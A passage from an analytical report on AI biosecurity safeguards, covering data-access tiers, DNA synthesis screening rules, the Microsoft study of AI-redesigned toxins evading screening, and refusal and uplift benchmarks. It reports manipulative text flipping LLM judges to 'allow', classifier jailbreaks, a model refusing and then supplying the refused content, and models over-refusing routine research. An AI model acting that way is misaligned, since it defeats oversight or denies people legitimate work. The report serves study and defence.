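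The prototype did have one clear advantage over language models, its resistance to manipulative text. When the team added such text to the plans, open-weight language models acting as judges changed their verdicts from block to allow. BioFirewall's verdicts stayed the same because it discards the text and examines only the plan's structured details. The team did not test the earlier step in which other software turns a person's request into those details, and nobody has yet shown that the system works in deployment.

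BioFirewall also has little to do with pandemics, since it leaves the screening of orders for pathogen DNA to the companies that make DNA. It checks where an edit lands partly because inserted DNA activated cancer genes in gene-therapy trials, and patients developed leukaemia. This danger is serious but mostly accidental. Someone planning harm with a downloaded design tool would have no reason to install BioFirewall. This kind of screen protects most when the developer hosts the tool and runs the screen itself, which is why NTI treats managed access as the foundation for its other safeguards.

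### Controlling the data instead

Researchers could undo Evo 2's data exclusion because the excluded genomes were public. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to restrict the most dangerous data before AI developers can obtain them. More than 100 researchers endorsed some form of data control at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had discussed the risks of early genetic engineering.

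The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Despite the similar name, they are unrelated to the biosafety levels for laboratories.

| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restriction |
| BDL-1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on how fast users can download |
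| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which species they infect | Confirmed identity and physical security keys |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes human-infecting viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment with further controls |

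In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights can contain much of what a model learned. This would be expensive, since ordinary secure environments lack the computing power to train large AI models.

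The proposed rules would cover only newly created data. The virus genomes that Evo 2's developers left out would mostly belong at BDL-1, but they are already public, so the rules would not have prevented the retraining of Evo 2. The proposal assumes that experimental results linking a virus's genes to its behaviour matter more than the genomes. These results are expensive to produce, and many of the most worrying ones may not exist yet.

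That idea could be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn dangerous skills from large amounts of public sequence data, restricting experimental results will achieve less, and the levels will need revision. But if the idea is right, data controls could make open models safer, because attackers would lack the data they need to retrain them.

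Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for all scientists, whether or not the government funds them. Scientists would classify their data before collecting any. A local committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The team wants these protections because researchers have sometimes waited months for access to human genetic data and found the decisions arbitrary.

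The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing can save lives. This is probably the right choice in an emergency, but even if the board restored the restrictions when the outbreak ended, it could not retrieve data that people had already downloaded.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended a related "if-then" strategy in a 2025 report on AI in the life sciences. If researchers collect a certain kind of dataset, officials should watch for the AI capability it might make possible. If that capability appears, they should watch for dangerous uses. The Academies thought a shortage of suitable data was holding back the most worrying abilities, such as designing a new virus from scratch.

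The if-then strategy gives an earlier warning than the capability thresholds that AI companies use. Companies test for these thresholds once they have a model, but a large new dataset on viral mutations could prompt an assessment before anyone trains a model on it. That extra time could be decisive for open-weight design tools, because an assessment after publication comes too late to change the release. However, officials who watch for new datasets could miss a model that gains a dangerous ability from old ones, a weakness the strategy shares with the BDLs.

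### Unclear threats and the burden on laboratories

Managed access places a definite burden on scientists to reduce a danger that experts still describe rather vaguely. Carter and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that it was unclear how people might misuse design tools, who had the skill to do so and how easily they could turn a design into a real organism. The answers affect whether checking users is worthwhile. A state weapons programme might build its own tools, and a beginner might be unable to use a design tool at all. If few dangerous people fall between these two groups, the checks will mostly inconvenience honest researchers.

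The burden would fall most heavily on universities. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about the cost of hosting and of hiring lawyers to write licences. Someone also has to keep checking users for years, which is difficult for a laboratory where the person who built the tool may leave after finishing a doctorate. Some interviewees had also had to negotiate with journals over which data could stay restricted. Foreign scientists may distrust a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee thought some scientists would hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts.

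When critics object that the threat is vague, the usual reply is that waiting for certainty would be dangerous. RAND (2026) includes managed access and safeguards for open models in a strategy of nine measures, and warns that some will take years to build. Guerra, its lead author, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. She is more concerned about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access for commercial reasons.

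Some evidence also suggests that design tools are becoming easier to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents built on language models could manage the first steps of working with such tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. They did not show that an agent could guide a beginner to a dangerous design, and they call for tests of this. Because the threat from beginners is plausible but unproven, the evidence favours hosting a new tool for a while. Its developer can still publish the weights later if the danger turns out to be small, although the delay disadvantages honest users.

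The reply to the objection about burden is that most tools would need few or no checks. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels, and anyone can use a level 2 tool hosted by its developer. They want funders to pay for computing and for shared platforms that would check users for many laboratories. CEPI, the vaccine coalition that also uses GPT-Rosalind, has already committed to a platform for its own tools.

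This answers the objection well for laboratories that have such a platform, but most of the money and infrastructure has so far only been recommended. A small laboratory with a level 3 tool and no platform would have to check identities itself, publish the tool openly against NTI's advice, or keep it private. If it kept the tool private, other scientists could not verify its results, and a journal might refuse to publish them.

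## DNA synthesis screening: phases set by date, and a repair made before disclosure

A protein or genome from a biological design tool is only a file until somebody makes the DNA. Laboratories often order that DNA from specialist companies, which can check an order no matter which AI model produced the design, even if nobody controls the model any more. The US government planned to tighten these checks in phases starting on fixed dates. By contrast, when a team led by Microsoft found that AI-designed sequences could get past the checks, it waited to publish the finding until screening companies had a repair in place.

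### How a company checks an order

*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack), written by the head of a DNA company, describes the usual screening procedure. The company compares the ordered DNA with databases of known threats. If it finds a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

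DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides. Under the US rules of 2024, the software must check every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It also works out which protein the DNA would produce and checks that in stretches of 66 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid, so the two lengths are nearly the same. Because a gene could start at any of three positions on either strand, the software has to try six translations of double-stranded DNA.

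A stretch of DNA counts as a sequence of concern if its best match is to a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, unless an unlisted organism has an identical stretch. Without that exception, the software would flag many ordinary genes that dangerous microbes share with their harmless relatives.

DNA companies agreed on a common procedure before the government published any guidance, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US health department, HHS, issued guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, partly because more laboratories had bought benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site (Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, 2023).

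Gammack calls the voluntary arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the sale.

AI adds a technical problem. Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but the danger comes from what a protein does, and proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job. An AI design tool can rewrite a dangerous protein so that it no longer looks much like the original but might still work. Nobody can add the new sequence to a database before the tool produces it.

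### The framework of 2024

The White House science office, OSTP, published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. The framework would require researchers with federal funding to buy from DNA companies that followed its rules. It did not directly order the companies to do anything, but those that ignored the rules would lose these customers.

| Date | What happened or was due |
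|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP publishes the framework, with purchasing rules due within 180 days |
| September 2024 | OSTP gives researchers a grace period until April 2025 |
| 26 April 2025 | Duties begin for companies that sell to federally funded researchers, with screening in stretches of 200 nucleotides |
| 5 May 2025 | An executive order tells agencies to revise or replace the framework |
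| 1 August 2025 | The deadline for the new version passes |
| 13 October 2026 | The framework's date for screening in stretches of 50 nucleotides, with a wider definition of a sequence of concern |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues a replacement |
| October 2027 | The replacement is due to be in full force |

The step planned for October 2026 was large. Companies would have to catch sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if they resemble nothing on a government list, and screen much shorter sequences.

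Shorter stretches matter because scientists are getting better at assembling genomes from small pieces. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, conclude in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. However, a short stretch is weaker evidence of where a sequence came from, because two related microbes may differ somewhere in 200 nucleotides but be identical over 50. Using shorter stretches could therefore make the software flag more harmless orders or, where the exception for unlisted organisms applies, ignore more stretches from dangerous organisms.

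### What fixed dates gain and lose

DNA companies benefit from knowing the dates. The supplier Eurofins Genomics warned its customers that the requirements for short pieces of DNA would become stricter in October 2026. With notice, a company can update its software, hire reviewers and set its prices, and its competitors have to bear the cost at the same time. Planning is much harder if the next phase begins whenever an evaluator is satisfied.

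But the framework did not use what companies learned in the first phase. It relied on self-attestation, in which an authorized person at the company signs a statement of compliance and updates it every year. Self-attestation does not measure how many dangerous test orders the company would miss or how many harmless ones it delays. Whatever those numbers were, the 50-nucleotide phase was due on 13 October 2026, exactly three years after HHS's revised guidance appeared.

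A phase set by date can begin too early. On 2 October 2026, Ram pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still had not issued the guidance on the new standard that it had promised before the deadline. Companies had eleven days left. If the phase had depended on an evaluation, the missing guidance would have been a good reason to delay it.

The same date can also be too late. Microsoft's researchers had evidence in October 2023 that AI could disguise a toxin so that screening software missed it, six months before OSTP published the framework. The framework gave companies nearly two and a half years to start screening for function. That may have been a realistic estimate of how long better software would take to develop, but no test result could have brought the date forward.

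The industry's schedule included no evaluation, and companies also lost much of the certainty that fixed dates are supposed to provide. The executive order came nine days after the companies' duties began. The government's web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, then announced a new version without giving a date. The new version came 15 months late, 23 days after the October step was due, so a company that had prepared for that step had spent money on rules that were about to change.

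Sentinel Bio has proposed goals that could serve as an evaluation. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic mock attacks. If the 90% covers only suppliers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would leave 28% of all suppliers either not screening or failing the test, and an attacker needs only one of them. Sentinel therefore also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are weak, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for honest customers to buy.

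### The replacement: tested software, dated phases

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening still works through federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements. Recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

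The biggest improvement is that NIST will test the screening instead of accepting a signature. NIST will decide what counts as a sequence of concern and run mock attacks on software and suppliers. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

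Suppliers cannot use a piece of screening software to qualify until it passes NIST's verification, but the policy's phases still follow set dates, spread over 340 days. If NIST has verified only two screening systems by October 2027, many laboratories might have no approved supplier for the DNA they need, and the government would then have to interrupt their research or postpone the requirement.

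This could easily happen, since NIST's duties depend on funding it may not receive. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, Drew Endy of Stanford University said NIST had a great deal to do in a short time. He still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

Other experts in the same account welcome the policy but think it leaves large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that it covers only federally funded researchers and excludes the shortest orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that it doesn't apply outside the United States and that scientists can modify DNA without ordering any. The policy also exempts the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require them to.

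Each supplier also sees only its own orders, so it can't tell whether a customer has bought related pieces elsewhere. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Hopkins suggests in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that an independent body should run a shared database, so that suppliers could report to it without seeing one another's orders. She expects that Congress would have to fund it.

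### The bills and the open letter

Only Congress can extend screening to everyone who sells DNA in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to do this, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, which might let the rules change as evidence comes in.

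The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills, with binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years. It also wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. A law on those terms would still take effect on a set date, but the reviews would let officials act on test results. The new executive policy requires a review only every four years, which is a long time given how quickly design tools are changing.

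California is considering a similar measure, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but worries that companies would struggle with rules that differ from state to state and that customers could easily evade those rules. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed national legislation, mainly because it would stop competitors from saving money by not screening.

In an open letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and many scientists also urged US lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The letter, quoted by Hindustan Times, calls screening "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available". Such a law would require little of the AI companies, since DNA companies would do most of the work, but the DNA companies are asking for it too. The signatories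 also include AI sceptics and safety organisations, according to a description reproduced by HEAL Security.

This unusual agreement had not produced a law by November 2026. NTI was aiming for early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles, along with the risk that the industry gains too much influence over its own rules. Hopkins also sees a possible benefit abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers might adopt US standards without a treaty.

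### The Microsoft study: repair first, publish second

The study began with a small experiment in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. With David Baker, a protein designer there, they used AI to produce alternative sequences for a known toxin and submitted them to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, read their paper at the workshop and told them they probably should not distribute it.

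They took the advice and worked on the problem for about two years with makers of screening software and other specialists. The resulting paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The team used open-source design software to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins. It then ran them through four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* describes.

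Thousands of the variants got past the screening software. The team then developed patches and tested again. Wittmann and colleagues report that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein. On average, the patched systems caught about 97% of that group.

The 3% does not cover designs that the team, relying on software predictions, thought less likely to work. Those designs would matter if the predictions were wrong. All the tests took place on computers, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* stresses, and nobody showed that any of the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The study is therefore strong evidence that the screening had a gap, but weak evidence of how useful that gap would have been to an attacker.

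Publishing in 2023 would have revealed the weakness while every supplier still had it. The design software was freely available, so readers could have tried the method. A published paper, like published model weights, cannot be recalled. Screening companies could distribute a patch quietly, and once they had, the paper was much less useful to an attacker but still useful to other researchers.

During the two years of secrecy, any supplier outside the group could go on selling DNA without knowing that its software had the weakness, and independent scientists could not look for a better repair. Computer-security researchers face the same problem, and they often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish a flaw, which puts pressure on slow companies. Biology probably justifies a longer wait, because a leaked method could do more harm than most software flaws, but two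 years with no public deadline depends heavily on everybody in the group working in good faith.

The team also staged access to its data by giving the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that divides it into tiers by how hazardous it is. Scientists who want access must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and those IBBIS approves sign an agreement restricting how they use the material. This resembles managed access to a biological design tool and has the same drawback, which is that outsiders need permission before they can fully check the results.

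This is a better example of staged work than the federal framework because the researchers told a small group first, built a repair, measured whether it worked and only then told the public. Publication depended on the repair, not on a date. But the people who made the repair also judged it, and some of them worked for companies whose products had failed the first test. NIST's planned tests would be more independent.

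A successful repair can also become outdated. IDT, a DNA supplier, lists continuous testing against new AI-made variants among the study's recommendations. A year after the study was published, Monrad and colleagues warned that AI agents were now so capable that many current screening procedures might need further patches. One of those colleagues, Tessa Alexanian, co-authored the *Science* study and previously built an open-source screening tool, so she knows the problem well but is not an independent judge of it. If screening needs frequent repairs, NIST cannot verify a system once and leave it on the approved list for years.

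### RAND's proposal for audit trails

Even when a sequence perfectly matches a dangerous protein, a supplier can't tell from the match why somebody designed it. RAND published *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* in June 2026, in which Berke, Kilian and colleagues propose that design tools keep a record of how they produced each sequence, which the customer could submit with an order. The proposal develops an idea similar to the signed design records that NTI recommended in 2024.

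The record has to be hard to falsify. Berke and colleagues would link its entries with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data change. If the first entry is r₁, its code is h₁ = H(r₁). Each later code also depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Altering the third entry would therefore change the third code and every code after it. The computer would sign the record with a key held in its hardware, and a shared log that accepts additions but no deletions would preserve it. If someone later rewrote the history of a design, the codes would no longer match the log.

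These techniques already work in other fields, and Berke and colleagues think the main obstacles lie elsewhere:

- No organisation exists to run the shared log and set its rules.
- The work of keeping records would fall unevenly on researchers. A large company could probably automate it, while a small laboratory might have to adapt its software by hand.
- Few institutions have the staff to read the records and act on what they find.

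They recommend that policymakers design the governance before anyone spends more on the technology. They also want groups of DNA suppliers to run a pilot in which customers voluntarily submit audit trails.

A voluntary pilot could measure how much work the records create and whether they help suppliers clear honest orders faster. It wouldn't show whether the records stop attackers, because attackers would not take part. Suppliers also couldn't treat a missing record as suspicious while most honest customers had none. That would become reasonable only if nearly all design tools kept records, and people can alter open-weight tools to stop them from doing so.

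Even an accurate record of the tool and settings used to produce a sequence can mislead, because the user could have lied about the purpose. Google DeepMind has demonstrated a related idea, SynthID Bio, which puts a watermark into the protein sequence itself, so the mark stays with the design even if somebody discards the record. The watermark may identify where a design came from, but the supplier would still have to find out what the customer wants it for.

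## What the gates measure, and what makes a developer advance or pause

The organisations in the five cases relied on very different evidence, and most of them judged their own work.

| Case | What changed, and in which direction | Evidence at the gate | Who decided | Stated rule for pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers, on Claude Opus 4 | Tightening: a filter on biological weapons, tested in steps and then switched on for everyone | Attacks by experts, the public and bounty hunters, plus automated tests | Anthropic | No rule for the rollout, but a tolerance for publicly known jailbreaks of one day in every five to ten |
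| Claude Fable 5 | Relaxing: a near-total block on biology, narrowed by topic and partly lifted for vetted scientists | A fall in blocked requests, with no published rate of missed ones | Anthropic, apart from the US government's ban in June | None published |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Relaxing: access widened from US companies to organisations worldwide | Checks on each applicant and an internal safety review | OpenAI | Broad grounds for cutting off a customer, none for halting the programme |
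| Design tools and open weights | Relaxing: publication of the weights, which is final | For gpt-oss, a test after hostile retraining; for Evo 2, tests of the model as released | The developers | For gpt-oss, OpenAI's High threshold; for design tools, NTI proposes levels but no procedure for tightening them |
| DNA synthesis screening | Tightening: stricter checks on fixed dates | Suppliers' signed statements under the 2024 framework, NIST's tests under the 2026 policy | The US government | None |

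The Microsoft-led team that studied DNA screening followed a clearer rule than most of the other rollouts, because it withheld its paper until suppliers had a fix. For most of the others, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the rollout. A gate that could stop a rollout has to test whether the model is dangerous without the safeguard, whether the safeguard holds up, and how much it hinders legitimate users.

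### Is the model dangerous?

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work is to test them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

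Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making a beginner anywhere from about four times less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

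The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After the trial, the team fitted a statistical model that pools the tasks, and estimated the success rate on a typical task with AI at about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

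The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they added no danger, because the uncertainty interval includes a substantial benefit from using them. The trial also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. A company that waited for such a trial at every gate would often be judging a model it had already replaced.

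Tests on a computer are quicker and have shown larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

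On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI did not help on one long virology task for which every participant received the key scientific paper, so a good part of a model's help may come from finding the right paper. Models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that more practised users could get more out of the same models. The sample was small, with just ten people answering all the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without.

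The two studies are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment. But a developer that relied on the computer study would probably have added strong safeguards in 2025, while one that relied on the laboratory trial might have released the same models with lighter safeguards.

Neither kind of study can easily be repeated for each new model when one comes out every few months. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index can, because it needs no new human participants. The index combines a model's scores on several tests into one number, using the same method as a general index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. SecureBio runs each test with identical settings. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the scores rise clearly from one generation of models to the next.

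An index like this can help spot a sudden jump that deserves a closer look, but it cannot show where danger begins. No point on the scale corresponds to a known ability to make a weapon, and a model with a higher score might not be more helpful in a laboratory. Refusals also distort the scores, and some newer models score below their predecessors because they decline more of the questions. A developer therefore has to test with the filters off to find out what a model can do.

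Human experts' scores are also becoming less useful for comparison. Before GPT-5.5's release, SecureBio found that an early version outscored every expert who had taken its virology test, with a score of only 52%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have rapidly reached the top of all the publicly described tests, and that outsiders know very little about the quality of most others.

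Anthropic found that its own tests could neither rule out a high biological risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). A gate therefore needs a rule for uncertain results as well as for good and bad ones. Anthropic added safeguards when it was uncertain about Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent.

### Does the safeguard hold?

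Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a dangerous answer and none succeeds. The calculation behind BioFirewall's limit on wrongful refusals also works here. For n independent attempts, each with a chance p of succeeding, it gives a simple upper limit at the usual 95% standard:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the safeguard could still fail up to 1% of the time, and after 3,000, up to 0.1%. One failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A developer that fixes the fault and wants to claim the 3/n limit should run a new set of tests.

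A safeguard that rarely fails still gives limited protection against somebody who can keep trying. If it fails on 0.1% of attempts, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore has to notice the attempts and close the account within the first few hundred.

Real attackers are harder to deal with because their attempts are not independent. They learn from each refusal, and a method that works once will probably work again. In Anthropic's public demonstration, a limit calculated before the final two days would have been badly misleading.

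The 3/n rule is still useful for dangerous questions that people ask directly, and for checking whether a new version has broken something. In tests of how well safeguards resist determined attackers, the testers' skill, hours and tools matter more than the number of attempts.

Anthropic now tries to automate more of that effort. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In October, Anthropic said it had met its goal of matching or exceeding the combined ability of all the bounty participants. It can run the system on every new version of a classifier, far more often than it could organise a bounty. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and a system designed by its own researchers may miss the same jailbreaks they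 would.

Shared blind spots also limit what a developer gains from several layers of protection. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.25% would get past both. Classifiers that learned from the same data, however, will tend to miss the same things. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, derives a simple upper limit for this situation. If γ is the chance of a shared weakness that could defeat every layer at once, and ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the layers' separate miss rates when that weakness is absent, then

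chance that every layer misses ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

With γ at 1%, the limit for the two classifiers is about 1.25%, five times the limit for independent classifiers. Adding a third classifier of the same quality lowers it only to about 1.01%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 1%. To prove a rate below 1%, the developer has to make the layers less alike.

BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, covers the simpler case of direct questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put every question to 52 models ten times. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered every question on one hazardous topic, which the paper does not name for safety reasons.

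These figures measure whether a model gives the requested information, but not whether the information is correct or would help anybody. They can also go out of date within weeks, as they did for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the change is not always an improvement. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on 2 July 2026, the refusal rate had fallen by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, and had hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 might therefore have passed a gate in May and failed the same gate in July, although it was still sold under the same name.

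Counting refusals can also overstate the protection. On one planning task, the early version of GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every answer, but SecureBio found that it often then supplied much of what it had refused to give. BioTIER also does not yet cover jailbreaks, though *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio's paper, lists them among the planned additions.

Developers of open-weight design tools also need to test the model's hidden layers. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, reports that harmful knowledge may persist there after data filtering, where a test of the model's ordinary predictions could miss it.

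### What does it cost users?

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. In an invented example, a model receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The developer then retrains the filter, and it wrongly blocks 85% fewer requests.

| | Original filter | After the 85% cut |
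|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 7,500 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught | about 526 | about 79 |

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each blocked request, reviews would take more than 4,000 hours with the original filter and about 630 with the new one. The new filter would also let thousands more honest users get their answers.

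This assumes that the new filter still catches 95 harmful requests. If the retraining lowered the catch rate from 95% to 90%, missed requests would double from 5 to 10, but total errors would still fall from about 50,000 to about 7,500. A developer that published only the total, or only the false positives, could present this as an improvement with no downside. Outsiders could not rule out a similar drop in the catch rate based on Anthropic's August announcement about Fable 5.

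Developers cannot realistically find the missed requests by sampling live traffic. In the example, about 9.95 million requests get through the original filter, and five of them are harmful. An auditor who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a one in 200 chance of finding a harmful one. Developers can measure false positives on real users, but they have to measure misses with planted questions, so the result depends on which questions they plant.

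The choice of questions also affects the measured rate of wrongful refusals for honest users. On BioTIER, most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its wrongful refusals were mostly on subjects close to the dangerous ones. These results make excessive refusal look like a problem with a few very cautious models.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts. Within each set, the form of the task stays the same and only the biological risk changes. Nine models reliably refused a separate group of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 3% to 91%, according to Applied Scientific's online *RefusalBench* results.

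The 91% figure was for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous questions and hardly any of its harmless ones. Kimi therefore looks too cautious to be useful on one test and reckless on the other. Differences in wording or settings might explain this, but a developer that chose its test after seeing the scores could pass almost any gate.

Some filters may even block legitimate requests more often than hazardous ones. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared routine research tasks with tasks that conceal a hazard. According to a summary in LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine requests more. This is a severe test because hidden hazards are hard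 to recognise, but a filter with that pattern would burden researchers while missing many of the requests it is meant to stop.

### Written rules for advancing, pausing and going back

A measurement works as a gate only if someone is required to act on the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or who holds a veto.

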